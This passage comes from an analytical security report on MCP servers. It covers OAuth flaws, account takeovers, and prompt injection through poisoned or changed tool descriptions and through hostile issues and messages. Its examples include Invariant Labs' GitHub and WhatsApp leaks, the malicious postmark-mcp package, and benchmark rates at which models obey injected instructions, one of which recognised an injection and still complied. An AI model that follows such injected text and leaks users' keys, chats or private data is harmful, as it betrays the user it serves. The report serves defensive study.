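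Of the 7,973 servers, 3,233 (40.55%) required no authentication and 2,428 (30.45%) used OAuth. The other 2,312 (29.00%) required a static token or API key that the operator had issued beforehand.

The 40.55% figure is approximate. It counts network addresses, so a service that runs on ten addresses counts ten times. When Zhou and colleagues later examined 1,118 of the OAuth servers, they discarded 387 as duplicates. The method may also miss some protected servers that answered the handshake with a bare error page, because they would have failed the format test. Neither search engine covers servers on private networks, where a missing check matters less.

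The researchers examined a random selection of the open servers. Most were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data, but one belonged to a company that had intended it for internal use and had forgotten to add authentication. Anyone who connected could query over 5,000 records in a customer database, with names, email addresses, phone numbers and postal addresses. The researchers do not report the size of the selection, so readers cannot work out how many of the 3,233 open servers expose something valuable. The share is probably small, but even a few per cent would be dozens of servers.

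### Nine flaws in the OAuth servers

Zhou and colleagues then tested 119 of the OAuth servers end to end. They connected to each with an ordinary MCP client, Copilot in the VS Code editor, and recorded the traffic. Their tool grouped the messages from each login so it could compare the consent request with the later exchange of the authorisation code for a token. Some flaws were visible in the recorded traffic. To find others, the tool sent altered requests, for example with a different redirect address, and the researchers inspected the consent pages by hand. They used their own accounts and stopped before taking over anyone else's.

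They sorted what they found into nine types:

| Flaw | What goes wrong | What an attacker still needs | Servers, of 119 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open registration | Anyone can register a client with any redirect address | A user who follows a link and approves | 114 |
| PKCE downgrade | The authorization server accepts a login without a PKCE challenge, or with the "plain" method | A copy of the authorization code | 81 |
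| Consent page bypass | The user is not shown where the code will go | A user who approves, and a program listening on that user's computer | 72 |
| Open redirect | The authorization server accepts a redirect address that differs from the registered one | A user who follows a link and approves | 28 |
| Blind client trust | The authorization server accepts a client ID that nobody has registered | A user who believes the name on the consent page | 12 |
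| Layer inconsistency | The MCP server requires PKCE from its clients but omits it in its own login to the upstream service | A copy of the upstream code | 12 |
| Nested context pollution | The MCP server puts a return address in an unprotected `state` value and trusts it when it comes back | A user who follows a link and logs in | 7 |
| Code replay | The authorization server accepts the same code twice | A copy of a used code | 6 |
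| Weak state | The `state` value is missing, fixed or predictable | A user who opens a forged link | 3 |

An attack through open registration works much like the attack on proxies described earlier, except that the user has to approve it on a consent page. One server with this flaw gave coding assistants access to an application's error reports. Zhou and colleagues obtained nine entries in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, seven of which concern open registration.

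A PKCE downgrade does less damage by itself, because a compliant MCP client sends a hashed challenge even if the server doesn't require one. The missing requirement matters when a client omits the challenge, or when an attacker can both strip it from the request and read the authorization code that is returned.

Of the 28 servers with open redirects, 15 accepted any domain the researchers substituted. The other 13 accepted only variations on the registered address, such as an IP address written as a single decimal number or a path that did not exist. For most of those 13, an attacker would need another weakness to receive a code.

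Some flaws were possible only on certain servers. Nested context pollution requires a server to send users to an upstream service and carry a return address through that second login. Of the 119 servers, 81 used an upstream login, and 40 of those carried a return address. Seven of the 40, or about one in six, trusted the address after the researchers had altered it. Dividing by all 119 servers would understate the rate among developers who could have made this mistake.

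### Two account takeovers, step by step

One of the open redirects was on a server that lets AI tools create, change and delete documents in an online workspace. Its authorization server receives a login request that names a registered client but gives a redirect address on an unfamiliar domain and contains no PKCE challenge. The authorization server should reject the request because the address doesn't match the registered one, but it shows the user a genuine login page. When the user approves, it sends the code to the unfamiliar domain. A program unknown to the operator then exchanges the code for an access token to the user's workspace.

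An exact comparison of the redirect address would have stopped this attack at the first message. Zhou and colleagues also blame the missing PKCE requirement, which they say amplified the open redirect. That is doubtful, because the attacker wrote the login request and could have included a challenge made from a secret the attacker chose, then redeemed the code with that secret. Requiring PKCE is still sensible, but it would not have prevented this takeover on its own.

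The other takeover involves a server for managing databases. It uses an outside identity provider for logins, so it has to store the address where each client should be sent after login. The server puts this address in the `state` value of its request to the provider, and encodes it but doesn't sign it.

The attacker starts a login, decodes the `state` value, replaces the return address inside it and sends the altered link to a victim. The identity provider accepts the request because it comes from the database server's registered client and names that server's registered redirect address, which passes an exact comparison. The victim logs in, and the provider sends the browser back to the database server with a valid code and the altered `state`. The database server then decodes the return address and forwards the victim's credentials to it.

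The server did not check the integrity of `state`. It could have stored the return address itself and sent the provider only a random reference to it, or signed the value and rejected any that came back changed. Developers who put unsigned data in the `requestState` field of the July revision are repeating this mistake.

### Was every server flawed?

All 119 servers had at least one confirmed flaw. But they make up only 4.9% of the OAuth servers that Zhou and colleagues found, and the selection method favoured weak servers.

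They kept only servers that advertised dynamic client registration, because arranging an ID by hand at each of the others would have taken too long. This reduced 2,428 servers to 1,118. They then removed 387 duplicates, 32 servers that needed no authentication, 573 that they could not test, and seven that completed the login without user action. Of the servers they could not test, 316 had strict corporate access controls and were probably better protected than those left in the sample.

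The most common flaw, open registration, follows closely from this selection. A server has the flaw if it lets strangers register and does not restrict their redirect addresses, and almost none of the tested servers restricted them. Servers that accept only clients arranged in advance cannot have this flaw, and the study tested none of them. In their discussion, Zhou and colleagues remark that all 1,118 OAuth-enabled servers advertise a registration address, as though this were a finding about OAuth servers in general, but they had selected the 1,118 for that property. Among all the OAuth servers they found, 46% advertised one.

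Whether open registration should count as a flaw is also debatable. The specification recommended dynamic registration from March 2025, and a developer who followed that advice would have built something close to what Zhou and colleagues marked as vulnerable. They recommend a list of permitted redirect addresses. The project-management company Asana now has one for its MCP server, according to the server's listing on AWS, and makers of some other applications have to contact Asana's support staff before they can connect. A small operator may not want to handle such requests. Zhou and colleagues also recommend moving to client ID metadata documents, though an attacker can publish one too.

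Open registration also gives an attacker nothing unless a user is tricked into following a link, logging in and approving a client they did not start. Phishing works often enough to make this a real risk, but it is a smaller one than a database that anyone can query.

Even so, the result holds up fairly well if open registration isn't counted as a flaw. At least 102 of the 119 servers (85.7%) had a PKCE downgrade or a consent page bypass, both of which the specification clearly forbids. Most servers open to self-registration had therefore also left out some other check, but nobody has tested servers that don't allow self-registration.

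Zhou and colleagues report 325 confirmed flaws, but their counts for the nine types add up to 335. One or more of those counts may therefore be wrong, and types with similar counts, such as PKCE downgrade and consent page bypass, may be in the wrong order. Open registration would still be the most common type, because its count is 33 higher than the next.

OAuth servers outside MCP have similar problems. Zhou and colleagues cite OAuch, an earlier project that tested 100 OAuth providers and found that 97 left at least one known threat unaddressed. Downgrades succeeded against 43% of the providers that supported PKCE. The MCP servers did worse on PKCE, at 68%, but the two groups and the test methods differ.

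Totals that come straight from automated scanners deserve even more scepticism. Schipper (2026), in *MCP server security scores are review prompts, not verdicts*, cites a July 2026 study, *Rethinking MCP Security*, in which existing scanners labelled 96.89% of MCP servers risky. The study concluded that these signals are unreliable. A different scanner, which Schipper ran on 74,101 servers, placed 63% of them in its lowest risk band. Zhou and colleagues rejected 54 of their own tool's 379 alerts as false alarms after checking by hand. For blind client trust, 18 of the 30 alerts were wrong, mostly because the tool stopped after five redirects and missed a later check.

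### Other counts of exposed servers

Security companies have been counting exposed MCP servers since 2025. Goldberg's *Exposing the Unseen* describes a search of Shodan carried out for the company Knostic. TrendAI, part of the security company Trend Micro, scanned the internet and reported the results in *MCP Security*, then repeated the exercise for *Update on Exposed MCP Servers*. *MCP Servers on the Internet* gives a count by Censys, which maps the internet continuously. The cloud-security company Wiz examined organisations' cloud accounts for *The risk hiding behind exposed MCP servers*. The most recent figure is from a personal blog post, Aleinikov's (2026) *MCP Server Security Best Practices & OAuth Guide (2026 Data)*, which used data from a directory of servers.

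| Who counted | When | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldberg | 2025 | Servers found through Shodan | 1,862 servers; all 119 that Knostic checked by hand listed their tools to a stranger |
| TrendAI | July 2025 | Servers with neither authentication nor encryption | 492 servers, offering 1,402 tools |
| TrendAI | A few months later | Exposed servers, in a repeat of the first scan | 1,467 servers |
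| Censys | 28 April 2026 | MCP services reachable from the internet | 12,520 services on 8,758 addresses |
| Zhou and colleagues | May 2026 | Live servers found through FOFA and Shodan | 40.55% of 7,973 without authentication |
| Wiz | July 2026 | Cloud environments in which Wiz found MCP | About one in six exposes at least one server |
| Aleinikov | 2 December 2026 | Remote servers in a directory | 53% of 8,774 without authentication |

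These numbers can't be meaningfully added or averaged because they count different things. A single cloud environment can hold many servers, and a single server can answer at several addresses. Knostic used Shodan, as did Zhou and colleagues, so the same machines may appear in both sets. Both studies also report on a group of 119 servers, but the matching number is a coincidence. Knostic requested a list of tools from its 119, while Zhou and colleagues tested the logins of theirs.

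Several of the counts also lack a usable denominator. TrendAI counted only servers without protection, so the near tripling of its count from 492 to 1,467 could mean that developers became more careless or that there were more servers. The company speaks of "rapid and insecure adoption", but its figures support "rapid" but not "insecure". A scan by the security company Bitsight, which SiliconANGLE (2025) described in December, likewise looked for servers that accepted connections without authentication.

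Knostic's result of 119 out of 119 has a related weakness, because its researchers searched for servers that answered an unauthenticated handshake. That tends to leave out servers that reject unauthenticated clients. Goldberg's statement that none of the servers were secure therefore applies mainly to servers that this kind of search can find.

News reports have simplified the Wiz figure. ThreatCluster's *Critical Vulnerabilities in Exposed MCP Servers Threaten Sensitive Data* (2026), reporting the research on 29 July, gives it as one in six cloud environments. Wiz's own page gives it as one in six of the environments that contain MCP, which are 80% of the total, so the share of all environments is about 13%. In April, SiliconANGLE (2026) had reported an earlier Wiz finding that only 5% of environments exposed a server. Exposure may have more than doubled in three months, or Wiz may have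 changed its method. Outsiders cannot tell which, because Wiz doesn't say how many environments it studied or how it selected them.

The counts also differ on protocol versions. Wiz found that nearly all the exposed servers still negotiated the original version of November 2024, which predates any authorisation rules. Censys found 89.4% of services on the version of March 2025. The scans may have caused part of this difference. In the old handshake, the client proposed a version and a server that supported it answered with the same one, so a scan that proposes an old version will find many servers using it. If so, neither figure is good evidence that the servers cannot use a newer version.

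Aleinikov's 53% is the newest figure but probably the weakest, because operators list servers in a directory for people to use, and a public documentation search has no reason to require a login. Still, it suggests that the July revision has not made open servers rare.

### What a visible tool list proves

Most of these scans rely on one request, `tools/list`. If a server answers it without requiring credentials, a stranger can reach the server and learn the name, description and arguments of every tool, which is useful to an attacker. Wiz points out that every MCP server has a standard way to provide this catalogue, which ordinary web services need not publish, so a single program can query them all.

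A server can show its tools to anyone but require a token to run them, so the list does not prove that a stranger can use them. Goldberg concluded from the list alone that a server was fully configured and capable of receiving commands. That goes further than the evidence, because Knostic called no tools. The researchers had good ethical reasons not to, since a call might have changed data or cost the operator money.

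Wiz found that about 70% of the exposed servers returned their full tool list to an anonymous caller. About 42% returned real data when Wiz called a tool, and about 10% exposed a sensitive system behind the server. Wiz cautions that anonymous access isn't automatically a risk and that many servers allow it by design.

Where the access is a mistake, the consequences can be serious. One server returned a named person's retirement-account balance without a login. Another exposed a company's internal issue tracker, which contained security cases and passwords written into the entries. Wiz also found tools for deleting customer records and for changing who may log in to which application, but did not call them, so it does not know how many would have worked. TrendAI's second scan has the same limitation. It found a tool called `execute_sql`, which runs database queries, on 70 hosts, but the name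 alone does not show whether the databases held anything private.

A missing login can expose so much because these servers, like the payment server in the earlier example, usually attach their own credential to every call they accept. These calls produce no failed logins or access denials, so they don't trigger the operator's usual alarms. Wiz therefore recommends that operators focus on prevention rather than detection, either by requiring authentication to reach the tools or by limiting the server's credential so that it can't access anything sensitive.

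A server's refusal to list its tools is equally weak evidence that it is safe. All the servers with OAuth flaws that Zhou and colleagues tested asked for a login first.

### When one caller inherits another's approval

A server can also authenticate its users correctly and then mix them up. Suppose the hosted repository server obtains a token from the code-hosting service when the owner first approves access, and stores it in a variable shared by the whole program. When a second caller asks for a file, the server uses the stored token and fetches the file with the owner's rights. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) calls this caller identity confusion. The attacker doesn't need to steal a credential, only to reach the server after a legitimate user has authorised it. In one of the paper's examples, an MCP server for the messaging service Slack loads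 a powerful token at start-up and uses it for every call, so anyone who can call the server can read and post messages under that account.

Huang and colleagues analysed the source code of 6,137 MCP server projects. Their program followed the path from each tool call to any sensitive operation, such as reading a file or contacting another service, and looked for a check that applied to the current caller. Where the code was ambiguous, they ran the server on their own machines and tested whether a call succeeded. They classed 2,846 projects (46.4%) as insecure.

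The 46.4% covers several problems, only one of which closely matches the description above. In 1,279 projects, there was no authorisation check. In 242, the server checked once, stored the result and reused it for everybody. In 1,639, the server made checks while running, but these relied on shared memory or covered only some of the tools. Some projects fall into more than one group. Huang and colleagues write in their abstract that most servers rely on persistent authorisation, but the last two groups together include at most 1,881 projects, less than a third of the 6,137.

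The true overall share could be higher or lower. The percentages in the paper's breakdown imply that the analysis classified only about 5,400 projects, and the insecure share among those would be closer to 53%. But the researchers looked at code, not running services. Many MCP servers are local subprocesses that only their host can call, and the specification does not require OAuth for them. The analysis counts such a project as insecure if it has no check, although the missing check matters little until someone makes the server reachable over a network.

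A second result suggests that far fewer projects may be open to a usable attack than have suspicious patterns in their code. The automated analysis classed as insecure about two thirds of the projects with over 1,000 stars on GitHub, a rough measure of popularity. In a preliminary study of 87 projects with at least 1,000 stars, Huang and colleagues found eight with authentication problems that could let an attacker run commands on the server remotely. The two analyses looked for different things, however, and eight popular projects is still a worrying number.

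As a remedy, they advise developers to create a separate session for each connection at the opening handshake, tie it to the token and the client's identity, and check every later call against it. The July 2026 revision removed both the handshake and the sessions, so this remedy can no longer be applied as described. Their sample code is also weak because it compares a stored client ID with a name that the caller supplies, and a dishonest caller can supply the right name. Under the current rules, a server can do the same job more simply by verifying the access token on every request, reading from it which user is calling, and using only the upstream credential that it has stored for that user.

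### The leak at Asana

Asana opened its MCP server to customers on 1 May 2025 to let them query their project data from AI applications. On 4 June it discovered a bug that could show one organisation's data to MCP users in another. The security company UpGuard (2025) writes that the bug appears to have been there since the launch, so it may have lasted about five weeks. Asana took the server offline, corrected the code, and on 16 June notified every customer with a user who had tried the feature.

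Asana estimated that about 1,000 customers were affected, according to Security Boulevard's *SaaS Security Alert* (2025). Other organisations may have been able to see their data, including details of tasks, comments and uploaded files. Asana described the exposure as potential and ruled out an outside attack, and UpGuard found no sign that anyone had viewed another organisation's data. TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data* states that the tool "was leaking data for a month", which is more than the published evidence supports.

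The cause is still unknown to outsiders. Lyons noted in The Register that Asana's incident report gives no details of the coding error. The symptoms would fit reuse of one customer's authorisation for another, a shared cache, or a database query that did not filter by organisation. In any of these cases, the checks in the OAuth flow would have helped little, because a customer with a valid token for the right server could still have received another customer's data.

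Asana asked its customers to review what they had recently obtained through the server and delete anything that did not belong to them. This is hard when an AI application made the request, because the model may already have included someone else's task list in a summary or passed it to another tool, and the customer may have no record of where each sentence came from. When the server returned on 17 June, Asana left existing connections switched off, so each customer had to reconnect manually.

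## How can a tool's text turn an agent against its user?

A server can check a caller's token correctly and still do what an attacker wants, as when the stranger's email in the earlier example led to a payment. The token shows whose agent is calling, but the model writes the call, and it can treat any text in its context as a request from the owner. The best current models usually avoid this error, but many others still make it.

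Hostile text can reach the model in four ways, and they call for different defences:

| Case | Where the hostile text is | Who can put it there | Where a careful user could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned description | In a tool's description from the start | The server's developer | In the full description, before connecting the server |
| Changed description | In a new description that replaces the approved one | The developer, or whoever takes over the server | Only in a warning from the host that the text has changed |
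| Interference between servers | In one server's text, about another server's tool | The operator of any connected server | In the arguments of the other server's tool |
| Hostile content through an honest server | In an email, issue or document that a tool returns | Any outsider who can write to the mailbox or repository | In the calls the agent makes afterwards |

### Instructions hidden in a description

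The security company Invariant Labs coined the term "tool poisoning" in April 2025. Its *MCP Security Notification* (2025) reports a test on Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. The researchers connected a server with a tool for adding two numbers. The tool's description included instructions for the model to read a settings file and the user's private SSH key, which gives access to other computers, and to pass their contents to the tool in an extra argument. When the user asked for a sum, the model followed these instructions. Cursor asked for approval first, but its dialog left out most of the arguments, so the user could not see the key.

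Invariant Labs recommends that hosts show users the whole description and mark the parts meant for the model. This takes little work to build but helps only people who read the text. The small firm's owner has three servers and might face dozens of descriptions, most of them dull and all written for a model.

Crude poisoning seems to be rare in public servers. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, collected the entire official MCP registry in August 2026 and scanned the source code of 14,353 servers for hidden instructions in tool descriptions. The scan found none, which puts the likely upper limit at about four servers, but it looked only for known patterns and would have missed disguised instructions. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study that reported tool poisoning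 in 5.5% of 1,899 servers. Kraishan warns that differences between such counts may come from the detectors as much as from the servers. Either way, a user who installs a server from the registry is more likely to get one that lacks a login than one with a poisoned description.

### Descriptions that change after approval

A host usually asks the user to approve a server only once, when the user connects it. The server can return a different tool description the next time the host requests the list of tools, which security researchers call a rug pull. *MCPThreatHive* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) points out that the protocol does not require tool definitions to have signatures or fixed versions. An audit therefore covers only the text that the auditor saw.

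Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) describes an attack on an agent connected to a trusted server for reading and sending WhatsApp messages and to an attacker's server that offered a "fact of the day". On its first launch, the attacker's server sent a harmless tool description, which the user approved. From the second launch on, the description contained instructions for the model. Hosts at the time did not tell users about such changes.

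The standard remedy is pinning. When the user approves a tool, the host computes a hash of its description and schema, a short value that changes if any character changes. The host recomputes the hash at every later request and asks the user to approve the tool again if it has changed. Pinning would have exposed the switch in the WhatsApp demonstration. It does not protect against a description that is hostile from the start, because the host would pin the hostile text.

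Pinning also produces warnings about honest servers, which change often. Kraishan compared successive versions of 8,900 servers and found that 51.1% had changed their advertised description, packages or web addresses. In 40.6% of servers, the meaning or destination changed at least once while every identifier stayed the same. A separate count found 370 servers that had moved to a different host under the same name, and most of these moves were surely routine. The registry doesn't record tool definitions, so nobody knows how often those change. If they change about as often as the other details, users will see many warnings and learn to dismiss them. A host application could reduce the number of warnings by showing only the words that changed.

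If a developer signs a tool's description, the host can confirm who wrote it and that nobody altered it in transit. This helps if someone else takes over the server's address without getting the signing key. It would not have helped against the "fact of the day" server, because the attacker wrote both versions of the description and could have signed both.

### One server's text and another server's tool

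In the WhatsApp demonstration, the new description of the "fact of the day" tool contained instructions to redirect messages sent through the other server to the attacker's number and attach the user's earlier chats. When the user asked the agent to send an ordinary WhatsApp message, it sent the chat history to the attacker, even though the "fact of the day" tool never ran. Invariant Labs calls this technique shadowing and had already used it to make Cursor send emails to an attacker instead of the recipient the user had named.

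Sandboxing the attacker's server would not have stopped the attack, because that server read no files and sent no messages. WhatsApp's encryption did not stop it either, because it protects a message in transit to whatever number the sender chooses.

The user had to confirm the WhatsApp message and could have stopped the leak at that point. But the dialog showed a phone number where the user might have expected a name, and the visible part of the message was a short greeting. The stolen chats were further along the same line, outside the window. Huang, Huang and colleagues found the same weakness when they tested seven MCP clients. Claude Desktop and Cline, an agent for programmers, included every argument in their dialogs, but users had to scroll sideways to read long ones. Five of the seven clients did not automatically check tool descriptions.

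This part of the problem is easy to fix. A dialog can wrap long lines, show the full recipient and highlight a number the user has never written to. Huang and colleagues go too far when they conclude that the choice of client matters more than the choice of model. Their results show that clients differ, but six of the seven clients used the same model, so the results cannot show how much models differ.

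Approval fatigue is harder to fix. An agent may make hundreds of calls in an afternoon, and a person who has approved ninety harmless ones will probably not study the next. Many hosts also let the user switch off approval prompts for a tool. *Security Advisory*, a post on the AI security blog Embrace The Red, calls the gradual slide into unsupervised use "normalization of deviance". Huang and colleagues also assert that this happens, but neither source measures it, so neither supports a numerical estimate of how much protection prompts give. A sensible host would save prompts for calls that send data out, spend money or delete something.

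Trail of Bits' *Jumping the line* (2025) argues that approval comes too late, because a tool's description influences the model as soon as the host loads it, before any tool runs. This is right about the attacker's own tool, which the user may never see run. The objection is less convincing about data theft, because in the WhatsApp case nothing left the computer until the messaging tool ran, and the user had one chance to refuse that call.

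### Hostile content through an honest server

Invariant Labs repeated the WhatsApp experiment without a malicious server. The attacker sent the user a message. When the agent listed recent chats, the model treated the message as an instruction and leaked the user's contacts. This took more work than poisoning a tool description, because the message had to imitate the format of the tool's reply. Invariant Labs suspects that models give tool results less weight than tool descriptions.

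The better-known demonstration concerns GitHub, the code-hosting service. In Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), a user has one public repository and several private ones, and connects Claude Desktop to them through GitHub's official MCP server. The attack took four steps:

1. The attacker filed an issue on the public repository, as any GitHub user can, and put instructions for the model in it.
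2. The user asked the agent to look at the open issues.
3. The agent read the attacker's issue and then opened the private repositories.
4. The agent wrote what it found there into a pull request on the public repository, where anyone could read it.

The pull request revealed the names of private projects and the user's salary and plan to move to South America. The model was Claude 4 Opus, which Anthropic had released days earlier.

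The attacker never held the user's token and did not need it. The agent presented that token to the correct server, which accepted it for calls that the user was entitled to make. Heise's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains that the agent could reach the private repositories because the server worked through the user's account. The task needed permission to read issues in one public repository. The agent could also read every private repository and write to the public one, and without either of these extra rights the leak would have failed. (*MCPThreatHive* describes the case as a theft of data from other users' sessions, which is wrong. All the data came from the account of the user who asked.)

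Invariant Labs stresses that the server's code had no bug and that GitHub could not fix the problem by patching it. A patch to the server indeed cannot stop the model from mistaking text it reads for instructions, but GitHub can still limit the consequences, for example through tokens that each cover a single repository.

### Keeping private data away from the exits

In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, Willison explains the attack by what he calls the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions and a way to send information out. An agent that lacks any one of the three cannot leak data in this way, but removing one is hard because useful tools tend to bring all three. The small firm's mail server brings all three on its own, since it holds private letters, delivers text from strangers and sends mail.

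Invariant Labs proposes limiting the agent to one repository per session. A program between the host and the server refuses any call that names a different repository from the previous call. This would have stopped the GitHub leak, but it would also block a legitimate request to copy a function from one project to another. The rule covers only the repository tools, so the agent could still email text from a private repository.

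Filters on outgoing data are less strict. In August 2025 GitHub (2025) announced that its MCP server would scan tool calls involving public repositories for secrets such as access tokens. A program can find tokens with few mistakes because they have recognisable formats. A filter of this kind would probably have let all the leaked text through, since salaries and travel plans have no such format.

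It can also be difficult to tell which tools can send data to outsiders. Embrace The Red discusses an MCP server for Slack that an administrator can restrict to posting in one private channel. The advisory warns that unsupervised posting there is unsafe, though users might assume otherwise. A chat service that shows link previews will generally fetch any address in a message. If the agent writes private data into such an address, the fetch sends that data to whoever runs the website.

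### postmark-mcp

Unlike the attacks above, the package `postmark-mcp` stole email without influencing the model. It appeared in September 2025 on npm, the public registry for JavaScript code, and let an agent send mail through Postmark, an email delivery service. Postmark had nothing to do with the package. The security company Koi, which discovered the theft, reports that the developer had copied Postmark's genuine code from GitHub. Fifteen versions worked properly before version 1.0.16 added one line that sent a blind copy of every email to an address the developer controlled.

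The model called a tool for sending email and received confirmation that the email had been sent. The tool's description was accurate, and so were the arguments in the approval dialog, because the server added the extra recipient afterwards. Even a model that resists every injection would have behaved the same way. A firewall would also have had little evidence of the copying, since the copies left through the same mail service as the originals. The log of sent mail did show the extra address, and Koi advises former users to search the log for it.

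Koi's account exaggerates in places. It says the tool was legitimate for months before it became malicious, but ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the first upload to 15 September and the malicious version to 17 September. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of malicious packages, followed on 26 September. Koi also guessed, from 1,500 downloads a week, that about 300 organisations were losing between 3,000 and 15,000 emails a day. Paubox, which sells secure email, reports only 1,643 downloads in total across all sixteen versions. That figure presumably includes automated downloads, so the number of victims may be much smaller than 300.

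Anyone who had pinned the package to version 1.0.15 would have avoided the theft, while a new user who installed the latest version would have been exposed to it from the first day. Postmark had not published an MCP server on npm at the time, so checking its website for an official package would have protected both. The developer soon deleted the package from npm, but copies already installed kept running.

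### How often do models obey?

*MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) describes the largest test on recent models, run in July 2026. The test combined 18 models with 45 attacks and 12 set-ups. Eleven set-ups were agent frameworks, the code libraries that connect a model to its tools, and the other was OpenAI's plain programming interface. In each test, the agent had a legitimate server for handling files and web requests, a malicious server with poisoned tools, and a folder containing a planted secret. The user's request was harmless. Shaikh and Montaruli checked whether the agent made a call that served the attacker and whether anything reached a web server standing in for the attacker's.

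The attacks succeeded in 2,113 of 9,215 completed tests, or 22.9%. The models differed enormously:

| Model | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 28.1% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

Success here usually means that the agent made the harmful call. The secret reached the attacker's web server in only 255 tests, or 2.8%. In another 1,067, the agent gave the attacker's address to one of the malicious server's own tools, which only recorded the call. A real attacker would have written a tool that passes the data on, so the rate of theft would lie between 2.8% and 22.9%.

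The low scores at the top of the table show real progress, but they do not guarantee safety. All the attacks used published techniques, so some models may have been trained on similar text. Every model also received the same attacks, and someone who kept rewriting an attack for one particular model would probably do better. A model can recognise an attack and still carry it out. Claude Sonnet 5 failed only ten times, but in four of those cases its answer identified the prompt injection and it then made the harmful call.

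Older results are much worse but out of date. *MCPTox*, a 2025 benchmark with over 1,300 malicious cases on 45 real servers, found attack success rates of up to 72.8%. *Weighing the Envelope* (2026) notes that MCPTox also found more capable models were often easier to exploit. That pattern no longer holds consistently. In July 2026, Anthropic's newer models did far better than its older ones, while Mistral Large 3 did twice as badly as Mistral Large 2. *When the Manual Lies* (2026) tested eight models of the GPT-4o generation on 32 poisoned tools, and GPT-4o followed the poisoned instructions almost every time. It also completed the user's request in about 99% of runs, so a user would have seen nothing wrong.

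*Breaking the Protocol* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) tested attacks from one hostile server on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. The attacks succeeded 47.8% of the time when the hostile server was the only one connected, 58.4% with two servers connected, 67.1% with three and 78.3% with five. The last figure is widely quoted and often misattributed to Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Most users have since replaced the models tested, but a similar rise is plausible for newer ones, because each added server brings more tools that injected text can make the agent misuse.

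### Can the software around the model help?

Nine of the twelve set-ups in the July 2026 test had success rates between 23.4% and 26.1%. Shaikh and Montaruli read the frameworks' source code and found that none examines tool descriptions before passing them to the model. They conclude that all the resistance they saw comes from the models.

The framework Pydantic AI is an exception in their results. It refuses to load two tools with the same name, which blocked 14 of the 45 attacks before the model read anything and lowered its rate to 16.6%. In five other frameworks, a name clash normally causes an error or makes one of the tools disappear. For these, the researchers merged the two tool lists and kept the malicious tool. This let them run every attack, but it may also have removed some accidental protection, so the frameworks may differ more than the percentages suggest.

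The researchers also wrote the kind of filter that security guides recommend, which flags descriptions that contain commands about other tools, encoded text or more than 500 characters. It caught 20 of the 45 attacks and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions, mostly because they included an instruction to use a related tool instead. Some of the attacks it missed were in another language or read like company policy, and others were in a tool's result, which the filter did not check. An attacker who can test a text against the filter will find a wording that passes, so the filter mainly stops careless attackers.

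Warning the model is an even weaker defence. Maloyan and Namiot told their models never to pass data between servers without the user's confirmation, and the success rate of attacks across servers fell only from 61.3% to 47.2%. *Weighing the Envelope* cites an experiment in which rewriting the prompt in the same way protected one model but made another more vulnerable, so this kind of defence needs retesting whenever the model changes.

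Strict separation worked better, but agents completed fewer ordinary tasks. When Maloyan and Namiot blocked every flow of data from one server to another, the success rate of attacks across servers fell from 61.3% to 8.7%, and the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 94.2% to 61.8%. When the system asked the user before each such flow, attacks succeeded 31.7% of the time and agents completed 87.4% of tasks. Newer models would score differently, but the conflict between blocking attacks and completing tasks will remain, because people connect several servers in order to move data between them.

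Nobody has accepted responsibility for checking tool descriptions. Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports of their findings to four organisations, which rejected them all. The maintainers of the MCP development kit answered that hosts should review tool calls. LangChain, the most downloaded of the frameworks, replied that its library should pass on descriptions exactly as it receives them. Microsoft pointed out that its documentation treats MCP servers as trusted. Each answer is defensible, and a library that silently edits descriptions would cause other problems. But together the answers leave the checking to the host's developer, who may not know that the underlying libraries do not check descriptions. *MCP-DPT* mapped existing defences to the parts of an MCP system and found a similar gap, with most defences protecting individual tools and few protecting the host or the supply of packages.

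### Deciding on the actions first

Before the model reads anything from outside, the host can also fix what the agent is allowed to do. The model sees only the owner's request and writes a plan, such as "search the mailbox for invoices, then summarise them". The host then carries out those steps and refuses all others. A stranger's email can still distort the summary, but it cannot cause a payment, because the plan has no step for one. Unlike a filter, this defence does not need to recognise the attack. Invariant Labs' rule of one repository per session is a more limited version of the same idea. It restricts the agent to the first repository it uses, whatever instructions an issue contains.

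Fixing the plan in advance makes the agent less flexible. The owner often can't say beforehand what the agent should do, and with a request such as "deal with whatever the customer asks in this email", the model can't plan until it has read the email. If the host then lets the model revise its plan, injected text can shape the revision, and asking the owner to approve each revision brings back the problem of approval fatigue.

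A fixed plan also doesn't determine the values used in each step. Suppose the owner asks the agent to pay this month's invoices. The plan correctly includes a payment, but the account number comes from an email, so a forged invoice can supply the wrong number without changing any step. To catch this, the host or the payment server would have to compare the number with the accounts the firm has paid before and ask the owner about any new one.

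## Which software flaws expose the machines behind the tools?

An attacker can also take over a machine in an MCP system by exploiting an ordinary bug in a client, a server or a developer's tool, without misleading a model or stealing a token. The client often runs on a laptop that holds private files, and the server may run inside a company's network, so the damage can extend well beyond the tools the server offers.

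### Why "it only listens on this computer" is weak protection

A program that accepts HTTP requests listens on a port, a numbered entry point at a network address. Many local MCP servers and test tools listen only on `localhost`, the address a computer uses for itself. Other computers cannot connect there, so developers often see no need for a login. But the user's browser is on the same computer, and it runs scripts from every site the user opens.

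Browsers separate sites by origin, the combination of scheme (such as `https`), host name and port. A script from `attacker.example` generally cannot read a reply from a program on `localhost`, but the browser may still let it send a request. If the request starts a program or deletes a file, the attacker doesn't need the reply. Security engineers call this attack cross-site request forgery.

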